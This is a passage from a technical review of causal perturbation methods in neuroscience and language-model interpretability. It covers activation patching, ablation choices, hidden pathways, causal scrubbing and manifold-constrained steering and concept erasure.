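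Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scored badly partly because every subject in a sentence has a grammatical number, so their probes were never trained on a state without one. Some newer methods try to keep the altered activity close to natural states. The selectivity score also covers only one other property, so an intervention could score well by leaving the grammatical number of "keys" intact while damaging much else that the model needs to write sensible text.

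### Stronger interventions and incoherent text

General damage is easy to see when a model writes freely. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) altered the internal activity of four language models to try to make them mention topics such as coffee, chess or yoga. They measured how often the topic appeared and had another language model rate the text's coherence. Its ratings had correlations of between 0.71 and 0.94 with those of human raters.

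As the changes to the activity got larger, the topic appeared more often at first, and then its frequency levelled off. At the highest strengths, every method made the text become repetitive. The logit lens and the tuned lens, which push activity towards particular words in the model's vocabulary, made models repeat fragments of "yoga". With other methods, the repeated text was often unrelated to the topic, for example "the one and only".

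Counting topic words isn't enough, because a model that writes only "yoga" passes the test even though it can no longer write coherently. When Bhalla and colleagues considered only text nearly as coherent as the unaltered model's, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Asking the model to mention the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the internal methods.

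If an experimenter tested a direction only at the highest strength and the model produced unrelated repetition, they would see only general damage and might conclude that the direction had nothing to do with yoga. At a lower strength, the same direction could have made the model mention yoga in an otherwise sensible sentence.

### Controls that make a general loss informative

The experimenter can separate the effect of a particular direction from the effect of any disturbance by also moving activity the same distance in random directions. When an intervention removes a property, the distance varies from one state to the next, so the control has to match it for each state. One random direction isn't enough, because its effect may be unusual. A direction no different from 19 random ones has a 1 in 20 chance of doing more damage than all of them. Some of the random directions should also have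 high natural variance, for the reason given above.

Testing a second task shows whether the damage is specific to the behaviour of interest. Suppose perturbing one direction lowers accuracy by 20 points on a task that should need the property and by 15 points on a task that should not. Random perturbations of the same size lower accuracy by 12 and 13 points. Perturbing the tested direction therefore does 8 points of extra damage on the first task and 2 on the second. Only the difference, 6 of the 20 points, is specific to both the direction and the task.

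The tasks should be about equally difficult, because the same drop in accuracy means different things at different starting levels. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors, whereas a fall from 60% to 59% hardly changes it. Sadagopan and colleagues reduced this problem by converting accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)) before comparing deficits. On this scale, the first fall is about 0.70 and the second about 0.04.

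Finally, the experimenter should vary the strength of the perturbation, because one that is too strong can cause so much general damage that it hides even a very specific effect. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing 820 directions for syntactic relations reduced its accuracy to 4.67%, and so did removing 820 random ones. This left nothing to compare, because 820 is more than the number of dimensions in the state. Elazar and colleagues also measured accuracy after each round of removal, and it fell much faster when they removed directions linked to a grammatical property than when they removed random ones. If accuracy had fallen equally fast in both cases from the start, the drop would not have been evidence that the model uses the property.

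## When an unnatural perturbation produces the expected effect

Experimenters judge null and non-selective results partly by comparing them with successes. If silencing area X has no effect while stimulating area Y biases a monkey's choices as predicted, Y looks like the better candidate for the representation. This comparison is fair only if the success is genuine. When a perturbation puts activity into a state that never occurs naturally and behaviour still changes as predicted, the unnatural part of the state either made no difference or caused the change.

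### Stimulating MT and V1

Jazayeri and Afraz think that a perturbation that selectively produces the expected effect, whether on or off the manifold, suggests that the chosen neurons contain the neural code. An off-manifold success may also show that the dimensions in which the activity was abnormal don't matter for the behaviour. In the four-unit example, flipping h1 and h2 but not h3 creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the choice still reverses, so the readout can't depend on h3 agreeing with the other two.

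Salzman and colleagues' classic 1990 microstimulation experiment on judgements of moving dots is probably a success of this kind. *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains that they recorded from clusters of cells in area MT as well as stimulating them, so they knew which direction each cluster preferred. A current can't reproduce each cell's firing rate and spike times, yet it biased the monkeys' judgements towards the cells' preferred direction. By Jazayeri and Afraz's reasoning, those finer details are probably irrelevant to this judgement.

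The bias matched the preferences of the cells at different sites, which is evidence that the current did not work through some abnormal route. A route unrelated to those preferences would bias the monkey in the matching direction at only about half of the sites, and at ten sites out of ten in about one experiment in a thousand.

But a dimension can matter at some sites and not at others. Many MT cells also prefer a particular binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, which covers 102 sites in three monkeys, the effect of the current on direction judgements depended on how strongly the cells at the site were tuned to disparity, even though depth seems irrelevant to judging direction.

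*A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* uses two transparent sheets of dots that move in opposite directions at different depths and together look like a rotating cylinder. Both directions of motion are present whichever way the cylinder turns, so the perceived rotation depends on which direction appears at which depth. Boosting rightward motion at one depth should therefore change the reported rotation, but boosting it at every depth should not.

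Stimulation of the primary visual cortex (V1) is more clearly off-manifold. People who receive it report a phosphene, an unfamiliar visual sensation. Strong enough stimulation also makes an animal orient reflexively. Jazayeri and Afraz infer that controlling this reflex doesn't require all the dimensions of V1's natural activity. The dimensions it doesn't require still seem to affect what a person sees, since the sensation is unfamiliar. When an off-manifold perturbation produces the expected effect, it can therefore show that a dimension is irrelevant to the behaviour the experimenter measured, but not that it is irrelevant to everything else.

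Jazayeri and Afraz also warn that off-manifold perturbations can activate extraneous pathways, which may interfere with behaviour or change it in unexpected ways. Experiments on language models suggest that an extraneous pathway could also produce exactly the behaviour the experimenter expected, which would be more misleading.

### A success built from two null results

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that patching along a direction succeeds only if activity along it differs between the two runs and changing that activity can affect the output. The direction can meet both conditions by being a mixture of two others, one that varies without affecting the output and one that could affect the output but never varies, although the natural assumption is that a single variable in the network meets both.

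Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2h2 + h3. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| What is patched | h1, h2, h3 afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2, both completely | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
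| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

Patching h1 alone has no effect because h1 is disconnected from the output, and patching h2 alone has no effect because h2 is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h2 dormant. Yet patching along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 works perfectly. The two runs differ by 4 in h1, so patching along this diagonal raises both units by 2. The rise in h1 doesn't affect the output, but the rise in h2 adds 4 to it.

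Measuring the distance from the natural states wouldn't reveal the problem. All natural states of this network have the form (x, 0, x). Patching h3 leaves the state about 2.83 from the nearest natural state, but patching the misleading direction leaves it only about 2.45 away.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in the MLP layers of language models. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on the layer's output.

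They tested this on the name-copying task from the work on backup heads. When a sentence mentions Anna once and Tom twice, certain heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name. The name mover heads then avoid that position and copy "Anna". Reversing the position signal should therefore make the model answer "Tom". The researchers used DAS to look for a direction carrying this signal in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after it.

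The table shows the average percentage of the correct name's logit lead that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name, and a negative value means the lead grew. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to something downstream, so the researchers split the direction there into the part that three name mover heads can read and the part they can't.

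| What is patched | In the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activity | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

The direction in the residual stream behaves like a real carrier of the signal, since the effect changes little when all the activity is patched or when the disconnected part is removed. In the MLP layer, patching one direction removes nearly half of the lead, but patching the whole layer removes none. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

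They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The effect disappeared when they patched the entire layer or only the connected part of that direction. They also showed that such patches are closely related to a popular method for editing facts in a model's weights, which may explain why the editing works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

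### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called these successes an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for illusions would also rule out directions that everyone considers genuine.

They apply the test to h3 in the copying network. The connected part of the h3 direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector without rescaling it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the intended change, so h3 looks like an illusion too.

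This result depends on the vector's length, which is less than 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, would make the apparent illusion larger. In this network, rescaling makes it smaller, and the output rises all the way to 5. But the misleading direction also passes the test after rescaling, because the network has only one connected direction, (0, 2, 1), so every direction with an effect has the same connected part. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h3. The test therefore fails in this network with or without rescaling. In GPT-2, the MLP layer has up to 768 connected directions, so two directions with an effect will not usually have the same connected part.

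The copying network is also a poor test case for deciding what counts as a genuine mechanism. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden units swaps the misleading direction and h3. Wu and colleagues similarly describe the network as copying its input in two equivalent ways. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer's activity with the residual stream, so there is more reason to treat the two as separate mechanisms.

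Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that natural activity usually varies in both connected and disconnected directions. A direction that follows this variation will overlap with the disconnected ones even if it accurately describes what the model represents, so overlap alone is not evidence of an illusion.

They also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the direction in the MLP layer changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. They note that the percentage of the lead removed can be misleading, because if the correct answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, it loses about half of its lead but is still the answer. But in this experiment the lead averaged about 3.5 logits, or odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1, which is a large change for one direction in one layer.

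Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction may only return the answer from the other run. The criticism doesn't apply to the name-copying experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

The best evidence against the MLP direction is the null result from patching the whole layer. That patch gives all the layer's units values from a single real run, so it is on-manifold for the layer. The null result suggests that the layer's ordinary activity doesn't carry the position signal to the output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer might instead contain two contributions that normally cancel, but they think this is unlikely because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair. An experimenter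 who finds an effective direction should therefore also patch the whole component, and be suspicious if patching the direction has an effect but patching the component doesn't.

### Adding an average difference

A patch can also activate an unnatural route without any search for an effective direction. Grant and colleagues call a unit, direction or subcircuit a hidden pathway if it is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects behaviour during an intervention. A simpler version of the network they used to demonstrate dormant changes shows how mean-difference patching can activate one. Its state has four coordinates, z1 to z4, which feed three units:

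u1 = max(0, 0.75z1 + 0.25z2 + 0.5z4 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, z2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, z1 + z2 − z3 − z4)

The network answers A if u1 + u2 + u3 is positive and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural states. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The experimenter adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

| State | z1, z2, z3, z4 | u1, u2, u3 | Score |
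|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, first kind | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, second kind | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B after patching | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after patching | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the A states | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

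Both patches change the answer from B to A. For the first B state, the whole effect comes from u3, which is inactive in all four natural states. An experimenter who saw only the answer would conclude that the difference vector captures how the network recognises A, although no natural A state uses u3.

Grant and colleagues attribute the patch's effect to this hidden pathway, but that is true only for the first B state. For the second, u3 stays inactive and u1 is 0.25, as in the first natural A state, so the two runs are identical from that layer on. The patched state is still unnatural, and it reaches A only because it keeps half of z4, a coordinate that is positive only in a B state. This divergence would not invalidate a claim about how the network gets from u1 to the answer, but it might invalidate a claim about how the network computes u1.

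As a test, Grant and colleagues project the patched states onto the convex hull of the natural A states. The network then no longer answers A, and they take this to confirm that the patch worked only because it diverged from natural activity. However, the projection sends both patched states to the average of the A states, which is the only point in the hull with a score of 0, and the network doesn't classify that point as A. The second B state also fails the test, although its patched version used an ordinary unit.

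Replacing each patched state with the nearest natural A state would be no better, since the answer would be A regardless of how the patch worked. Leaving the patched state alone and switching off u3 is more informative. The answer for the first B state then returns to B, while the answer for the second stays A.

### Planting hidden pathways

Nobody knows beforehand which units in a real language model have the role of u3, so in a September 2026 preprint, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 combinations of model, task, pathway and other settings.

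A planted unit responds to activity along one direction at a later layer, but only above a threshold that none of the benchmark prompts reaches, so the model's answers to those prompts stay the same. In three types of pathway, the planted units act through new units, one existing unit or 64 existing units, and they can push individual units outside their usual range. In the fourth type, the in-range pathways mentioned earlier, each unit stays within its usual range and only the combination of values is unnatural.

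The models' two main tasks were choosing "he" or "she" and choosing a singular or plural verb. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways. If the answer flipped, they counted the intervention as a success through the wrong mechanism.

They then asked whether any measure could identify these cases without access to the pathways. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range of average scores across the four models. It groups the three types of pathway that can push units out of range as "visible".

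| Measure | Pronouns, visible | Pronouns, in-range | Verbs, visible | Verbs, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local principal components | 0.21–0.43 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later units | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Projecting later activity, then clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

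Both distance measures at the patched layer did worse than guessing on the pronoun task, for every model and type of pathway. As in the copying network, the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activity than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking perturbations change the decision, while genuine successes often need larger ones.

Distance carried some information when the analysis included failed interventions. For one type of pathway in GPT-2, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.74 for finding interventions in which the pathways supplied most of the decision. Among successful interventions, the ones researchers use as evidence, its AUROC for finding wrong-mechanism cases was 0.38. The stricter test that Grant and colleagues outlined, which adds the off-manifold part of a patched state to many natural states, scored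 between 0.23 and 0.87.

The clamping test works more like switching off u3. The experimenter records the range of each later MLP unit in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while holding every unit within its range, and measure how much of the answer's lead disappears:

HPC = max(0, lead before clamping − lead after clamping) / typical natural lead

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. If "she" leads by 4 logits in a patched model, clamping reduces this lead to 1, and natural leads are typically 3, then HPC is 1.

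Clamping scores high on visible pathways partly because of how Liu and Chen defined the correct answers. They defined them by switching the pathway off, and for pathways made of new units, clamping does almost the same thing. They therefore regard in-range pathways as the real test, and clamping often did little better than guessing on those. Projecting later activity onto nearby natural states before clamping raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and for verbs in Qwen, but the score for pronouns in Qwen was still only 0.48.

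Scores for individual configurations are also unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853. Averages over many configurations are more reliable.

### Searching where the information is not

When DAS is trained with visible planted pathways present, it can use them as shortcuts. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on these pathways. For verbs, the share was 47% to 76% in Qwen but at most about 7% in GPT-2, perhaps because GPT-2's own signal was easier to use.

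Liu and Chen then stopped DAS from using the directions most likely to contain the real signal, which were the 32 in which natural activity varied most and the one DAS had found before they planted anything. If this removes the real signal, the experiment should give a null result. But with visible pathways present, DAS still changed the pronoun on 12% to 26% of examples in GPT-2, and all of these successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. In the other three models, it succeeded on 8% to 20% of examples, again mostly through the pathways.

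The verb task shows why the exclusion also needs checking. In the Pythia models, restricted DAS succeeded on 16% to 24% of examples with visible pathways, but only 20% to 51% of those successes relied mainly on those pathways. The real signal for verbs probably extends beyond the 32 excluded directions.

An off-manifold method can therefore produce a false success where the result should be null. The undecided experimenter's perturbation works 90% of the time if the chosen units contain the code and 5% of the time if they don't, so a success should raise confidence from 50% to about 95%. If a search finds a hidden pathway half the time when the code isn't there, a success should raise confidence only to about 64%. Testing the direction on new prompts may not help, because the pathway can work on those too. Liu and Chen evaluated all their interventions on prompts that were not used to train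 DAS.

In the MT experiment, Salzman and colleagues could predict the bias from the cells' preferences, which they had measured independently of the current's effect. DAS instead chooses a direction because patching it produces the predicted answer, whatever route the effect takes.

Changing what DAS optimises can help. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for moving later-layer activity away from the natural activity that accompanies the intended answer. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when they excluded the real signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but 92–100% of the remaining successes still relied mainly on those pathways. They haven't tested the penalty on the larger models.

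### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often such pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the original models, adding the name-copying task for three of them. They flagged a success if clamping removed more than a typical natural lead. For full patching, mean-difference patching and standard DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task.

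In a positive control using models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used visible pathways, so visible pathways probably account for no more than about 1% of successes in the original models. But it flagged at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. Even if 30% of all successes relied on in-range pathways, the test would flag only about 0.8% of all successes. The test also covers only MLP units at the last position in the text, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or earlier positions.

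Restricted DAS gave mixed results in the original models. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded 2,232 times across the three tasks when only the direction of greatest variation and the one DAS had already found were excluded. The test flagged none of these successes, which is consistent with a genuine signal spread over several directions. In Qwen, the test flagged 49 of 154 successes on the verb task, all of them at the last position in the text. For standard DAS at the same position, it flagged only 2 of 808.

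In the flagged Qwen cases, the patch pushed normally active units outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates for a wrong mechanism. They can't check the diagnosis because there is no planted pathway to switch off. Clamping can also exaggerate how much the answer depended on the clamped units if later layers react to the clamp itself.

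## Keeping interventions close to natural activity, and what that costs

An unnatural state can make an intervention succeed or fail for the wrong reason, so several methods for trained networks try to keep the altered state natural. These methods often reduce general damage, but they also rule out some of the perturbations that would show which variables a system uses.

### What to put in place of a removed component

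The simplest ablation sets a component to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. The table compares the main alternatives. The fourth column gives the four-unit example's accuracy after each kind of ablation of h1.

| Ablation | Replacement | Natural for the component alone? | Accuracy after ablating h1 | Damage from optimal ablation, relative to this method |
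|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Often not | 100% | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over many inputs | Often not | 100% | 33.0% |
| Resample | Value on a random input | Yes | 75% | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | Value on a matched input that lacks the relevant information | Yes | 75% | 88.9% |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Not necessarily | 100% | 100% |

The last column comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which introduced the method in the bottom row. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small one at a time on the name-copying task and measured how far the model's predictions moved from its original ones. The figures are for the median component. Their counterfactual inputs were the same sentences with random names, so the new activity still fitted most of the activity in the other components.

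Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information that later parts of the network need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that never occurred in training. To measure deletion alone, they replace the component's output with the constant that disturbs the predictions least. Resampling amounts to picking a constant at random, so on average it can't do less damage than the best constant. They attribute any damage beyond that of the best constant to spoofing. For the median component, this extra damage is about 89% of the effect of zero ablation and 82% of the effect of resampling.

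Optimal ablation can miss a component that the system uses, as the four-unit example shows. Replacing h1 with any constant between −1 and 1 keeps accuracy at 100%, because h2 is enough, so optimal ablation gives h1 no importance. By Li and Janson's definition, the fall to 75% under resampling is entirely due to spoofing. But that fall and the equal one under counterfactual ablation are the table's only evidence that the readout uses h1. Optimal ablation measures how well a system could perform without a component, and a system with redundant components may perform just as well without one it normally uses.

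Optimal ablation doesn't guarantee a natural state either. Researchers find the replacement constant by gradient descent. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search starts from the component's average and runs for up to 1,000 steps. Li and Janson acknowledge that the result may trigger mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are a reason for caution about that argument.

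Researchers can check the older methods on models with known circuits. In *InterpBench* (2024), zero ablation of components outside the known circuit often had significant effects, while mean and resample ablation had little or none. Zero ablation can therefore make an irrelevant component look important. The comparison somewhat favours resampling, because the researchers trained these models using swaps of activity between inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives a likely reason for the difference. Zeroing a component also removes the part of its output to the residual stream that is common to all inputs, which later components may rely on. Mean ablation keeps that part.

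The choice of ablation can also change how good a whole circuit looks. Li and Janson compared the circuit earlier researchers had found by hand for the name-copying task with circuits found by an automatic search. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with the best constants, the search found a circuit of the same size with only 29% less error than the one found by hand. With the other kinds of ablation, it found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less error. An experimenter using those methods might have rejected a circuit that was close to the best available.

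### Resampling everything that a hypothesis calls irrelevant

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses resampling to test a whole hypothesis. The experimenter specifies which activity matters and what it represents, then replaces each piece of activity with its value on another input, chosen at random from those that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same.

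In the four-unit example, the right hypothesis is that only h1 and h2 matter and that they represent the stimulus. To test it, the experimenter takes h1 and h2 from other trials with the same stimulus, and h3 and h4 from any trials. Accuracy stays at 100%. If the hypothesis is that only h1 matters, h2 also comes from any trial and accuracy falls to 75%, so scrubbing can reveal that a hypothesis has left something out. But if the hypothesis is that h1, h2 and h3 all matter, accuracy also stays at 100%, because all three come from trials with the same stimulus. Scrubbing therefore can't reveal that a hypothesis includes too much.

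A pass is also a null result, so it needs the usual evidence that the measure could have detected a change. Individually natural replacement values also often form an unnatural combination. Even when the hypothesis is correct, h3 is inconsistent with h1 and h2 on half of the trials. Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that create divergent states on purpose. If such inconsistencies disrupt the network, a correct hypothesis could fail the test.

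### Training an intervention to match natural states

Standard DAS looks for directions whose patching produces the predicted output, wherever the patched states end up. Grant and colleagues add a term called the counterfactual latent loss, which penalises patched states that differ from natural ones:

L(ĥ, h_CL) = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ (ĥ · h_CL) / (‖ĥ‖ ‖h_CL‖)

Here ĥ is the patched state, and h_CL is the average of natural states in which the variables have the values ĥ should have. If a patch is meant to turn a king from Paris into a queen from Paris, h_CL is the average state for prompts about women from Paris. The first part of the formula penalises distance from that average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, giving this loss a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural states without reducing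 accuracy.

They also made a version of the loss that compares the two states only along the directions assigned to each variable, and tested it on synthetic data. The data had ten classes, one for each combination of a two-valued feature and a five-valued feature, plus noise and 16 irrelevant dimensions. They trained a small network to identify the class. With standard DAS, the earth mover's distance along the two features was 0.032, and 99.7% of interventions gave the predicted answer. The new loss reduced the distance to 0.007 and raised that share to 99.88%.

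In this experiment the new loss replaced the behavioural one, so training did not optimise for the predicted answer. The high accuracy is therefore better evidence than the same figure from standard DAS, which selects directions because they change the answer. The new directions also worked better than those from standard DAS on a part of the grid not used in training.

The synthetic data suit the method, though, because each class is a single cluster and its average is an ordinary member. In the network with the hidden unit u3, the natural A states come in two kinds, and the network doesn't classify their average as A. If the hypothesis doesn't distinguish the two kinds, the loss pulls patched states towards that misclassified average. Grant and colleagues also warn that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. Liu and Chen's penalty on later layers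 had the same limitation.

### Projecting altered states onto a learned manifold

Another approach is to make the intervention first and repair the state afterwards. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples, on a billion residual-stream states from a middle layer of Llama models. To repair a steered state x, they mix it with random noise ε,

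z = (1 − t)x + tε

with t = 0.5, and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides the details of the state, including, ideally, the unnatural ones, and the model fills them in with typical values.

They steered Llama 8B along 500 randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder, with and without this repair, and had a language model rate the text. At the same level of fluency, text generated with the repair expressed the intended concept more strongly. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat "the determination of the method for". With the repair, it wrote a sentence about testing methods. Some of the incoherence that strong steering causes therefore comes from leaving the manifold, and a direction that seems to do only general damage may still have a selective effect.

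The repaired states are only roughly natural. Luo and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples. For Llama 8B, it was 2.60 between two natural samples and 5.93 between natural states and states generated from pure noise. Sparse autoencoder reconstructions, which start from real states, scored 6.91. Applying the repair to unsteered states also raised the model's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the autoencoder. An experimenter who uses such a repair should also test it on unsteered states, since otherwise its side effects look like effects of the intervention.

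The diffusion model also treats each token's state separately, without using the rest of the text, so a repaired state may be plausible for some word in some document but not for this word in this sentence. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a similar model conditioned on a written description, which narrows the range of plausible states but still doesn't match them to the context.

A repair can also undo the perturbation. Suppose the experimenter flips h1 in the four-unit example, so the three copying units become −1, 1 and 1. The only natural combinations are all +1 and all −1. With t = 0.5, a perfect diffusion model would return all three units to +1 about 72% of the time and set all three to −1 the rest of the time. Either way, h1 matches the other two units again, and the experiment no longer tests h1. If an effect disappears after the repair, it may have depended on an unnatural state, or the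 repair may have erased the change. Decoding the intended variable from the repaired state helps distinguish these cases.

### Following a curve instead of a straight line

When a concept lies along a known curve, the experimenter can steer along that curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which for weekdays is a loop. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. These also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to the right day and some of the rest to neighbouring days.

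They then moved the internal state from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line. At each step they measured how far the output probabilities were from the nearest point on the second curve, and averaged these distances over the path.

They also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for internal states that would produce it. The last two columns of the table show how closely those states followed the internal curve, with the straight line as a baseline. A value of 1 would be a perfect match.

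| Task | Output distance, curved path | Output distance, straight path | Match (R²), states found by search | Match (R²), straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve moved the probability through the days in order. Steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single answer. This is because, if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day is favoured. An experimenter who tested only that point would see a general loss and might conclude that this part of the activity does not specify the day,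 even though both ends of the line produce an ordinary answer.

In another task, the model learned from its prompt that words were arranged in a five-by-five grid. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the row and mostly left the column alone, and steering along the other did the reverse. Steering in a straight line again produced jumps. Steering was therefore more selective when it followed the natural shape of the model's internal activity.

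These tasks are close to a best case. The answers are the concepts themselves, and the researchers knew their order beforehand. Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where the internal state may already resemble the output. The researchers restricted the backwards search to 32 dimensions in which natural activity varies a lot, so the search could not have found unnatural states elsewhere that produce the same outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues note that concepts such as refusal or flattery, which show up over whole passages, remain to be tested.

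### Erasing a concept without leaving the manifold

Non-selective damage is a particular problem when removing a concept, as the experiments on grammatical properties in BERT showed. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) propose in *MANCE* that an edit will damage other information less if it stays on the manifold. Their method trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and finds which direction to move each state to mislead the probe. It then keeps only the part of the move that lies along the local principal components of the nearest natural states, and limits each step to a fraction of the distance to those states. After several steps, it trains a new probe and continues.

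They tested this in 119 settings. In 39, they removed flattery, gender or safety from the states of one of 13 language models. In the other 80, they removed one of 40 facial attributes from the states of an image model, using one of two sets of control concepts. They measured leakage, which is how far a new probe's accuracy in predicting the removed concept exceeded the majority-class baseline. They also measured the loss of accuracy in predicting the control concepts, and compared methods at the same limit on that loss.

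Applying the method after an existing one removed much more of the concept than the existing one did alone. When control accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 1 point, adding the method after INLP cut average leakage in the language models from 15.2 to 1.8 points, and adding it after LEACE cut leakage from 19.1 to 1.5 points.

Avitan and colleagues tested whether the manifold mattered by comparing their best version, MANCE++, with one that could move in any direction. The table shows each method's average leakage and, in brackets, the number of language-model settings, out of 39, in which it could stay within the limit.

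| Largest permitted loss on control concepts | Along the manifold | Any direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 (33) | 5.7 (20) |
| 3 points | 0.0 (37) | 9.8 (30) |
| 5 points | 0.0 (38) | 10.0 (32) |
| 10 points | 0.0 (39) | 9.8 (33) |

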